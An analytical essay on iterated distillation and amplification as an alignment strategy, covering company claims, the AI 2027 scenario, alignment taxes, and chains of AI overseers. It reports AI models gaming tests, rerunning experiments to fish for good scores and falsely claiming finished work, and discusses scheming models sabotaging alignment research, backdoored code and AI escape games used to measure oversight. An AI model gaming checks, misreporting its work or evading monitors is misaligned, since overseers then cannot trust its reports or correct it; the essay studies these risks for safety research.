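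For language models, METR's older results give only a rough idea of the gap. GPT-4, which had no special training in reasoning, managed tasks that take a person about 4 minutes, while o1 managed tasks that take about 40. But o1 was also almost two years newer, and GPT-4 could write out some of its steps when it worked as an agent, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of long reasoning.

H could avoid much of the loss by letting each assistant reason at length whenever H consults it. The assistants would then be more capable but use more compute, and distillation would mainly reduce that compute. The gap may also narrow as models improve. Pachocki (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, reports that better base models and some architecture changes improve reasoning without written steps. H would then get better quick answers but have less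 written reasoning to inspect.

### A company that says it uses IDA

Deep Cogito, a San Francisco start-up, says it trains its models by IDA. Its *Cogito v1 Preview* (2025) describes two repeated steps. In amplification, the model uses extra computation to reach a better answer, with techniques such as chains of thought, checking answers and sampling several responses. In distillation, the company trains the model's parameters to reproduce the improved ability. The company started from pretrained Llama and Qwen models and says it used the method in every domain, not just those with checkable answers. A small team developed the first models in about 75 days.

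Deep Cogito's *Cogito v2 Preview* (2025) puts more emphasis on distillation. The company trained three of its four new models mainly to answer better without reasoning first. It also trained the largest model's reasoning directly, to discourage it from wandering on the way to an answer. Deep Cogito says this model matched the latest version of DeepSeek-R1 with chains of thought 60% shorter, but remained somewhat behind the best closed models. The eight models the company had released by then cost less than $3.5 million in total to train, including more than a thousand training experiments but excluding the pretraining, which other companies had paid for.

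If these figures are right, the loop can be quick and cheap to run, which supports Christiano's view that iteration need not add much delay. They provide little evidence about the aligned version. Deep Cogito calls IDA an "alignment strategy", but presents its main attraction as producing models whose intelligence isn't limited by their overseer's. In the steps it describes, no person splits the questions or decides what counts as a good answer. The second announcement says that developers need reliable ways to supervise systems much smarter than people, but neither announcement describes any check on inner alignment, such as inspecting the new model before it produces the next round of training data.

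Shorter reasoning could even make such an inspection harder. If distillation works well, a model that used to write out a questionable step can take that step without writing it down, and inspectors have to look for it in the network's internal activity.

### IDA in *AI 2027*

In 2020, Kokotajlo thought that IDA's best feature was that it might be ready early. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a fictional account of how superhuman AI might arrive, includes IDA as one of its breakthroughs. In the story, a company called OpenBrain uses IDA in March 2027 to train Agent-3, which becomes better at programming than any human. Agent-3 thinks for longer, uses tools and consults other AIs. OpenBrain keeps the best results and uses reinforcement learning to train the model to reach them faster.

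Kokotajlo and colleagues write that early versions of this loop had worked for years on mathematics and code, which have clear right answers. In their story, the models then become good enough at judging less clear-cut work, such as the quality of a finished product, that developers can run the loop on many more tasks. But the models' judgment has then replaced H's, which was the part of IDA that was supposed to keep the system aligned.

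Agent-3 is misaligned, though it isn't plotting against OpenBrain. It is honest only about things that training can verify, and otherwise tries to produce work that looks good. Copies of Agent-3 then help to align its successor, Agent-4, and fail partly because they can't tell success from failure. By September 2027, Agent-4 is willing to scheme against OpenBrain. A faulty assistant in IDA could similarly weaken the inspection of the next model, but IDA's chain of models is built to preserve the judgment of H, and OpenBrain's has no equivalent of H.

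The scenario attributes the wrong goals to training that rewards success at tasks and often can't distinguish honest claims from those that only look honest. It doesn't blame IDA. It is also a story, and its authors later added that 2027 had been their most likely year for such AI, with median estimates somewhat later. Still, it fits Kokotajlo's earlier rating surprisingly well. IDA arrives early and helps start a rapid takeoff, but OpenBrain uses it for capability and tries to align the models by other means. If companies follow the same path, date-competitiveness could become a disadvantage, because the loop would speed up the development of the systems that a safe version has to compete with.

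### Letting the AI split the task

Mai, Kaczér and colleagues (2025), in *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values*, propose keeping human judgment in the process but leaving the splitting to AI. Their system has a planner, which may become far more capable than people, and a human-level AI that developers keep aligned with people as their values change. One round goes like this:

1. The planner splits a hard task into subtasks that the human-level AI can handle.
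2. The human-level AI solves each subtask and judges whether the solution fits human values.
3. The planner puts the pieces together.
4. A program checks whether the complete solution is correct.
5. Reinforcement learning rewards the planner for passing that check and for the judgments on the pieces.

This would remove the cost that Dung and Mai blame for the lack of IDA systems. (Florian Mai worked on both papers.) It would also fit current training methods better than IDA does, because the planner could be a reasoning model trained with verifiable rewards. But nobody judges whether the assembled solution fits human values. Mai and colleagues have to assume that a planner trained on good pieces will also combine them well. They call this assumption the part-to-complete generalization hypothesis.

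They illustrate the risk with an AI that has to book a restaurant for a group. It asks each guest for their favourite restaurants, finds one that everybody likes and books a table. Each of these steps is harmless alone. But if the AI books before it looks for a restaurant everybody likes, it reserves a table at every restaurant anybody named, which would mean 18 bookings for six guests with three different favourites each.

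Mai and colleagues suggest limiting how a planner can combine subtasks, for instance by banning loops inside other loops, which would have prevented the extra bookings. They also suggest not making the subtasks too simple, since that leaves more of the difficult reasoning to the way they are combined, and having the human-level AI judge a summary of the whole plan. These measures look useful against accidental mistakes. They would be harder to rely on if the planner had a wrong goal, because it would choose the subtasks and their order, and might also write the summary.

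They argue that harmful behaviour is harder to hide in a system built from checked parts. This is plausible if the harm lies in one of the parts, but much less so if it comes from how the parts are combined, as with the harmful program that a prize entrant imagined running on HCH's well-meaning workers. They also acknowledge that their framework addresses outer alignment and does not directly address inner alignment. A team that adopted it could save years of human work on splitting tasks, but would still need a reliable way to find out what goal the planner had learned.

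## Could such a system help to build an aligned superintelligence?

A team that could reliably tell what goal one system had learned would still be a long way from an aligned superintelligence. Kokotajlo's suggestion from 2020, to use IDA as a stepping stone to one, has three premises:

1. IDA produces an aligned system well above human level.
2. That system can solve the rest of the alignment problem.
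3. It does so before a rival builds something powerful and unaligned.

Someone who gives each premise a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all three together only about 34%.

The commenter debating Kokotajlo had another route in mind, which depends on different premises. In it, trillions of safe systems solve humanity's ordinary problems, including its failure to coordinate.

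### What the first system has to get right

Premise 1 assumes that the system is aligned. A team can't sensibly hand alignment research to M without some reason to think that M has no hidden goal of its own, so the team has to deal with inner alignment first.

The standard for M is lower than it would be for a superintelligence, though. Developers can keep M offline, ask it only for arguments and experiments, check some of its work, and stop using it once the research is done. A model that is sometimes careless or flatters its users could still be useful under those conditions.

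A deceptively aligned model probably couldn't help to build an aligned superintelligence. Alignment research is the job it would have most reason to sabotage, because the results help to determine its successors' goals. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) analyses a plan much like Kokotajlo's, in which each generation of AI agents gathers the evidence that the next generation is safe. The plan requires that the first agent isn't scheming, meaning covertly pursuing a hidden objective.

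The stepping-stone argument makes the inner alignment problem smaller, but a team still has to solve that smaller problem before anything else can start. If failed inspections delay IDA by two years, they also delay the research that IDA was supposed to do.

### A tax that research can bear

IDA's running costs matter much less for a system that does alignment research than for one that competes in a market. As Leike explains in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, a research system has no customers to lose, and everyone benefits if its developers share the results. In a market, an alignment tax can reduce adoption. Leike's example is OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was less widely adopted, though he warns that this is only a correlation.

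Suppose the alignment work for a new model would cost 1% of the model's development budget if an unaligned system did it. Now suppose that using an aligned system instead carries a 1,000% tax, so that the same work costs eleven times as much:

1% × (1 + 10) = 11%

A company could afford a tax of that size, which is exactly the tax in the ten-question example when Amp(M) judged all of M's attempts. A stepping stone may therefore not need to meet Christiano's target of 10% overhead.

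Leike adds that the calculation works only if the tax doesn't rise much from one generation to the next. If it rose tenfold, to 10,000%, the next round of alignment work would cost 101% of the budget, more than developing the model.

There may also be a solution that works for every later generation, so researchers would need to find it only once. The tax would then matter little unless it pushed the cost above what humanity could raise in time. If the untaxed work would cost $1 billion and people could raise $50 billion, they could afford a tax that brought the total to $11 billion but not one that brought it to $100 billion. Leike thinks a tenfold or even a hundredfold tax could be acceptable, depending on the figures.

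If alignment research falls behind AI capabilities, people have to slow or pause AI progress, and Leike expects coordinating this to be very difficult. Extra computation can also cause delay. On a fixed stock of chips, a week's work takes eleven weeks if it needs eleven times as much computation, which uses up most of a three-month lead. A rich company could rent more chips, but it can't so easily use money to speed up the years of research needed to make IDA safe.

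### How well does AI do research?

Premise 2 requires a system that is good at research. No IDA system exists to test, so the available measurements are of ordinary commercial models, which have improved quickly this year. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents complete research tasks without help. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

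The success rates vary a lot with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

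Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's own caveat that some of the improvement may come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate. People still supply most of the ideas. Pretraining researchers credited every central idea for GPT-6 Astra to a person, but some of them said they had developed ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Safety monitoring researchers credited people with every idea they named for both models. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep this advantage for long.

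Epoch AI tested whether two models could invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing one (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. Epoch AI compared the results with a recent method invented by people, which neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after adjusting for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

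Both models also made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would produce a good score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and Sol's write-up didn't mention the reruns. If scores are normally distributed, the best of ten runs of a useless method will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the method's true score.

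In Epoch AI's test, anyone who suspected a lucky score could run the method again. A misleading result about whether a model has a hidden goal would be much harder to check by rerunning the method.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on less clear-cut work. They gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of model use, and asked the original researchers to grade the results. One question, about how far people can control the personas that language models adopt, is close to alignment research. The agents did all the engineering without help, including hundreds of experiments, but the graders rejected both of the agents' papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

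The agents failed mainly in judgment. Both began with ideas similar to the original researchers', tested them on tiny or artificial datasets, and gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. They sent drafts to AI reviewers, which found many of the faults the human graders later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Unlike Epoch AI, Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt to disguise poor results.

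Two papers are a small sample, the graders knew that an AI had done the work, and developers have since released stronger models. But nearly all the failures recurred when one experiment was repeated with GPT-5.6 Sol. Epoch AI has since tried six models on its own staff's work, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

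AI does far better at research when there is a score to improve. The agents that Anthropic set to work on weak-to-strong training beat two human researchers by a wide margin on a small test. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), an automated search that ran its own experiments found a post-training method that scored 69.4%, against 48.0% for the standard method.

These results look better for IDA than for full automation. A model that is strong at engineering but has poor judgment is a good assistant for somebody with good judgment, and in Amp(M) the human, H, decides which questions are worth asking and when to give up on an approach. Kirgis and colleagues deliberately left out that human role. But distillation has to teach M the same judgment, because otherwise every later round depends on H for it, and the research can go no faster than H.

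The AI reviewers might help with that if models can recognise bad research better than they can avoid producing it. Developers could then train the models on the reviews, much as in the approval-based version of IDA. Kirgis and colleagues raise this possibility but can't tell whether the reviewers could distinguish good research from bad or would have rejected any paper, since both papers under review were bad.

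### Errors that nobody notices

Bowkis and colleagues argue that the plan could go badly wrong even if M becomes an excellent researcher and has no hidden goal, because people could end up with convincing evidence that a dangerous system is safe.

They are concerned with tasks that have no clear test of success and on which human judgment is systematically unreliable. One such task is deciding what an experiment on a small, deliberately misaligned model implies about a much more capable one. Nobody can safely check the answer by deploying the capable model and watching what it does. Physicists believed for decades in an ether that carried light waves until experiments corrected them, but in alignment the first correction might be a catastrophe.

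Human researchers make these errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the errors in AI research to be harder to find. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that people notice. AI systems may also make mistakes that reviewers aren't used to looking for, or rely on arguments that no person can follow. Models already sometimes misreport their work when a task is too hard. Given impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of cases. This misreporting was fairly easy to catch because everybody knew the tasks were impossible.

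Correct research can also mislead if people combine it wrongly. Suppose an agent produces ten papers on whether its successor is scheming, and before reading them you think there is a 50% chance that it is. Each paper is certain to be favourable if the successor is honest and has a 25% chance of being favourable if it isn't. If all ten are favourable and you treat them as independent, the chance of scheming falls to about one in a million. But if there is a 10% chance that all ten share a mistaken assumption that would make them favourable either way, the chance of scheming is about 9%.

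Copies of one model may write a great many papers, and these papers are especially likely to share assumptions. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, estimates that 10,000 agents could write about a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. A thousand people reading full time could read about 100 million words a day. The agents would write roughly 10,000 times as much as the people could read, and if the number of agents grew as fast as the world's computing power, the ratio would reach a million within four years.

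People don't need to read every token, because IDA condenses the work. H reads ten answers rather than the thousands of hours of work behind them. But this doesn't help if the answers all share an assumption that none of them states.

Bowkis and colleagues doubt that IDA, debate or recursive reward modelling would solve this problem as they stand. Splitting the question "is the next system safe?" can leave subquestions on which experts still disagree, such as "how relevant is this experiment?" H then has to combine ten uncertain answers without knowing how far they depend on one another, and the existing methods have no good procedure for this. Splitting still helps if each piece is easier to judge correctly than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true in alignment research.

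Bowkis and colleagues describe what could happen but don't estimate how likely it is. Some of their argument can be tested now. They suggest giving people research problems that are hard for them but easy for experts, to see whether AI help leads to better answers or only to more confidence. They also suggest having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new results. Developers would score these results by how well another agent could predict the original conclusions from them. People would then have less to review and fewer overlapping results to combine.

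### Chains of overseers

If one AI system can safely oversee a slightly stronger one, a chain of such steps might reach a superintelligence. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates how often such a chain would succeed.

"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" tested language models in four games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent from deceiving it or escaping. It rated every model in both roles with Elo scores, the system used in chess, and compared these with a general rating based on people's votes for the models' answers. It also estimated the chance that oversight succeeds when the system at the end of a chain of overseers has a general rating 400 points above the first overseer's. In chess, a player rated 400 points above an opponent would expect to win about ten games in eleven.

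| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Villagers discuss who among them is secretly a killer, and vote | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge decides which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An inspector looks for a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor tries to keep an AI from escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

Debate does much worse than it seems to, because a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. The estimates are already for the best number of steps in each game.

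More steps don't always help, because each one is easier but every one has to succeed. The formula that Engels and colleagues use shows when a chain is worth having. Let both roles benefit equally from general ability, and let the overseer have some advantage over an opponent of the same general ability. For a total gap of 400 points, the chance of success is:

| Overseer's advantage at equal ability | One step | Two steps | Four steps |
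|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 6% | 2% |
| 400 points | 50% | 58% | 52% |
| 800 points | 91% | 94% | 93% |

If the overseer has no advantage, a chain makes things worse. Even when the advantage is large, dividing the gap into more steps adds only a few percentage points.

IDA is designed to provide such an advantage. Engels and colleagues tested single models as overseers (except in Mafia, where five villagers worked together), so their figures may be too pessimistic for IDA. But the advantage would have to be large. For a 95% chance of getting through six rounds, H's team would need to succeed in 99.1% of inspections, which corresponds to a rating about 830 points above M's in every round.

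The figures have other weaknesses. The models dated from 2025 or earlier and behaved deceptively because they were prompted to. The researchers also calculated the results for chains from single games without running any chains, and in a real chain, one bad step could make the next more likely to fail. The games still show that the advantage varies greatly with the task. In Debate and Wargames, more capable models were better overseers but hardly better opponents. In Backdoor Code, greater ability helped the opponent more, mostly because stronger models were better at writing backdoors that worked, rather than at hiding them.

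### Getting better by being corrected

Engels and colleagues treat each step as a win or a loss. Christiano hopes instead for a broad basin of corrigibility, in which a slightly misaligned model helps H to correct it. He expects this because H wants to stay in control and to know about mistakes, so a model that cares about H's approval has a reason to help with both and to pass the same attitude on to its successor.

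A simple model shows what this requires. Let e(n) measure how far M is from being fully corrigible after n rounds. Suppose H and M together remove half of the existing error in each round, while training adds one unit of new error:

e(n+1) = 0.5·e(n) + 1

An error of 8 shrinks to 5, then 3.5, and approaches 2. If M instead hides its faults so that H removes nothing, the error grows by one unit per round, from 8 to 9 to 10. Christiano's hope depends on M starting in the first case, and on new errors not getting larger as M becomes more capable.

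The hopeful alternative ending of *AI 2027* relies on a chain of this kind. OpenBrain slows down and builds Safer-1, a misaligned research system that thinks in plain English, so people can read its reasoning and keep it under control. The company creates Safer-2 by trying different training environments until the reasoning shows the right goals. Safer-2 then helps to build and oversee Safer-3, which is much smarter and whose reasoning people can no longer read.

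One recent critic of this plan thinks it breaks at the second system, Safer-2. If the company tries training environments until the system's reasoning looks corrigible, it will find a system that looks corrigible, but there are many ways to look corrigible without being so. The company then trusts Safer-2 with work that people can't check, and if it is even slightly wrong about Safer-2, it has no way to find out from Safer-3.

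The severity of this problem depends on how many bad systems pass inspection. Suppose that of 100 training environments, 10 would produce a truly corrigible model, which would always pass, and 18 of the other 90 would produce a model that passes but only looks corrigible. A model that passes then has a 36% chance of being truly corrigible, however long the team keeps trying. If better inspections reduced the 18 to 1, the chance would be 91%.

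The critic also argues that today's experiments are only weakly related to the real dangers, which come from systems that improve themselves, keep learning while they work and gain far more options than they had in training. Another participant answered that in the story the models had been learning on the job since well before Safer-1. That answer addresses learning on the job, but it doesn't show how a system would behave when rebelling first became a realistic option.

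The criticism seems right about any plan that selects models by how aligned they appear. It applies less to Christiano's own proposal, because he also wanted overseers who could understand how M reaches its answers. Without that understanding, H can't tell whether M is in the basin where its errors will shrink or is hiding its errors.

### Which research speeds up first?

Premise 3 is about time, and the helper that IDA was meant to provide may already be arriving without IDA. OpenAI says that by September it had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that the company is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI also says it doesn't know how to safely let AI fully take over the work of improving AI.

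Ordinary models will therefore probably be used to help build an aligned superintelligence before IDA systems are. IDA could still help train a more trustworthy successor, but it would no longer have the early start that Kokotajlo valued.

An automated researcher can also work on capabilities, and Lermen expects that work to speed up more. Coding and mathematics have tests that an agent can train against, whereas honesty and corrigibility are hard to define. Suppose a rival is two years from building something dangerous and alignment researchers need one more year, so at the present pace alignment would be finished first. If AI then does 80% of capabilities work and 50% of alignment work in almost no time, the remaining human work limits the speed-up to five times for capabilities and two times for alignment. The rival would need under five months and the alignment researchers would need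 six.

There is some weak evidence of such a difference. The OpenAI staff who got ideas from Codex worked on pretraining, not on safety monitoring, and GPT-6 Astra did worse on coding tasks when OpenAI presented them as safety research. But people decide how much of this labour goes to each kind of work. OpenAI reports that documented human effort on safety and alignment grew by 77% between January and September, the largest absolute increase among its major research areas.

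The schedule is tight even if the speed-ups are equal. Lermen combines estimates that AI computing capacity doubles every seven months and that the computing needed for a given result halves every eight months. Together, these trends double effective computing capacity about every 3.7 months. During the 30 weeks that six rounds of IDA took in the earlier example, it would grow by a factor of about 3.6. Shortages of chips, data or time for experiments could slow this growth, and automation might not remove them.

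The lead over open-weight developers is only a few months, so a team would probably need its rivals to slow down too. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

### Trillions of safe systems

The route the commenter suggested in 2020 addresses coordination directly. With help from trillions of safe systems, people could agree not to build an unsafe superintelligence, and take as long as they liked to build a safe one. They wouldn't need a theory of how to align a superintelligence before making that agreement.

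A trillion systems, more than a hundred for every person alive, would certainly help with parts of the problem. They could draft agreements, look for terms that each side prefers to a race, and check that data centres comply. It is less clear that they could make people want to agree. Companies and governments can fully understand each other and still prefer to win, and safe assistants that do what their users want would help them compete as well as cooperate.

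This route also requires more reliable inner alignment than using the system as a stepping stone does. A research system can work offline in a few closely watched data centres, but trillions of systems would work everywhere. If each had a one-in-a-billion chance of a serious lapse on a given day, a trillion of them would have about a thousand lapses a day. If they were copies of one model with a hidden goal, they could all act on it at once.

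Building trillions of systems also takes time, and during that time a less careful developer could build something else. People would therefore have to do the hardest part of the coordination before they had most of the systems' help.
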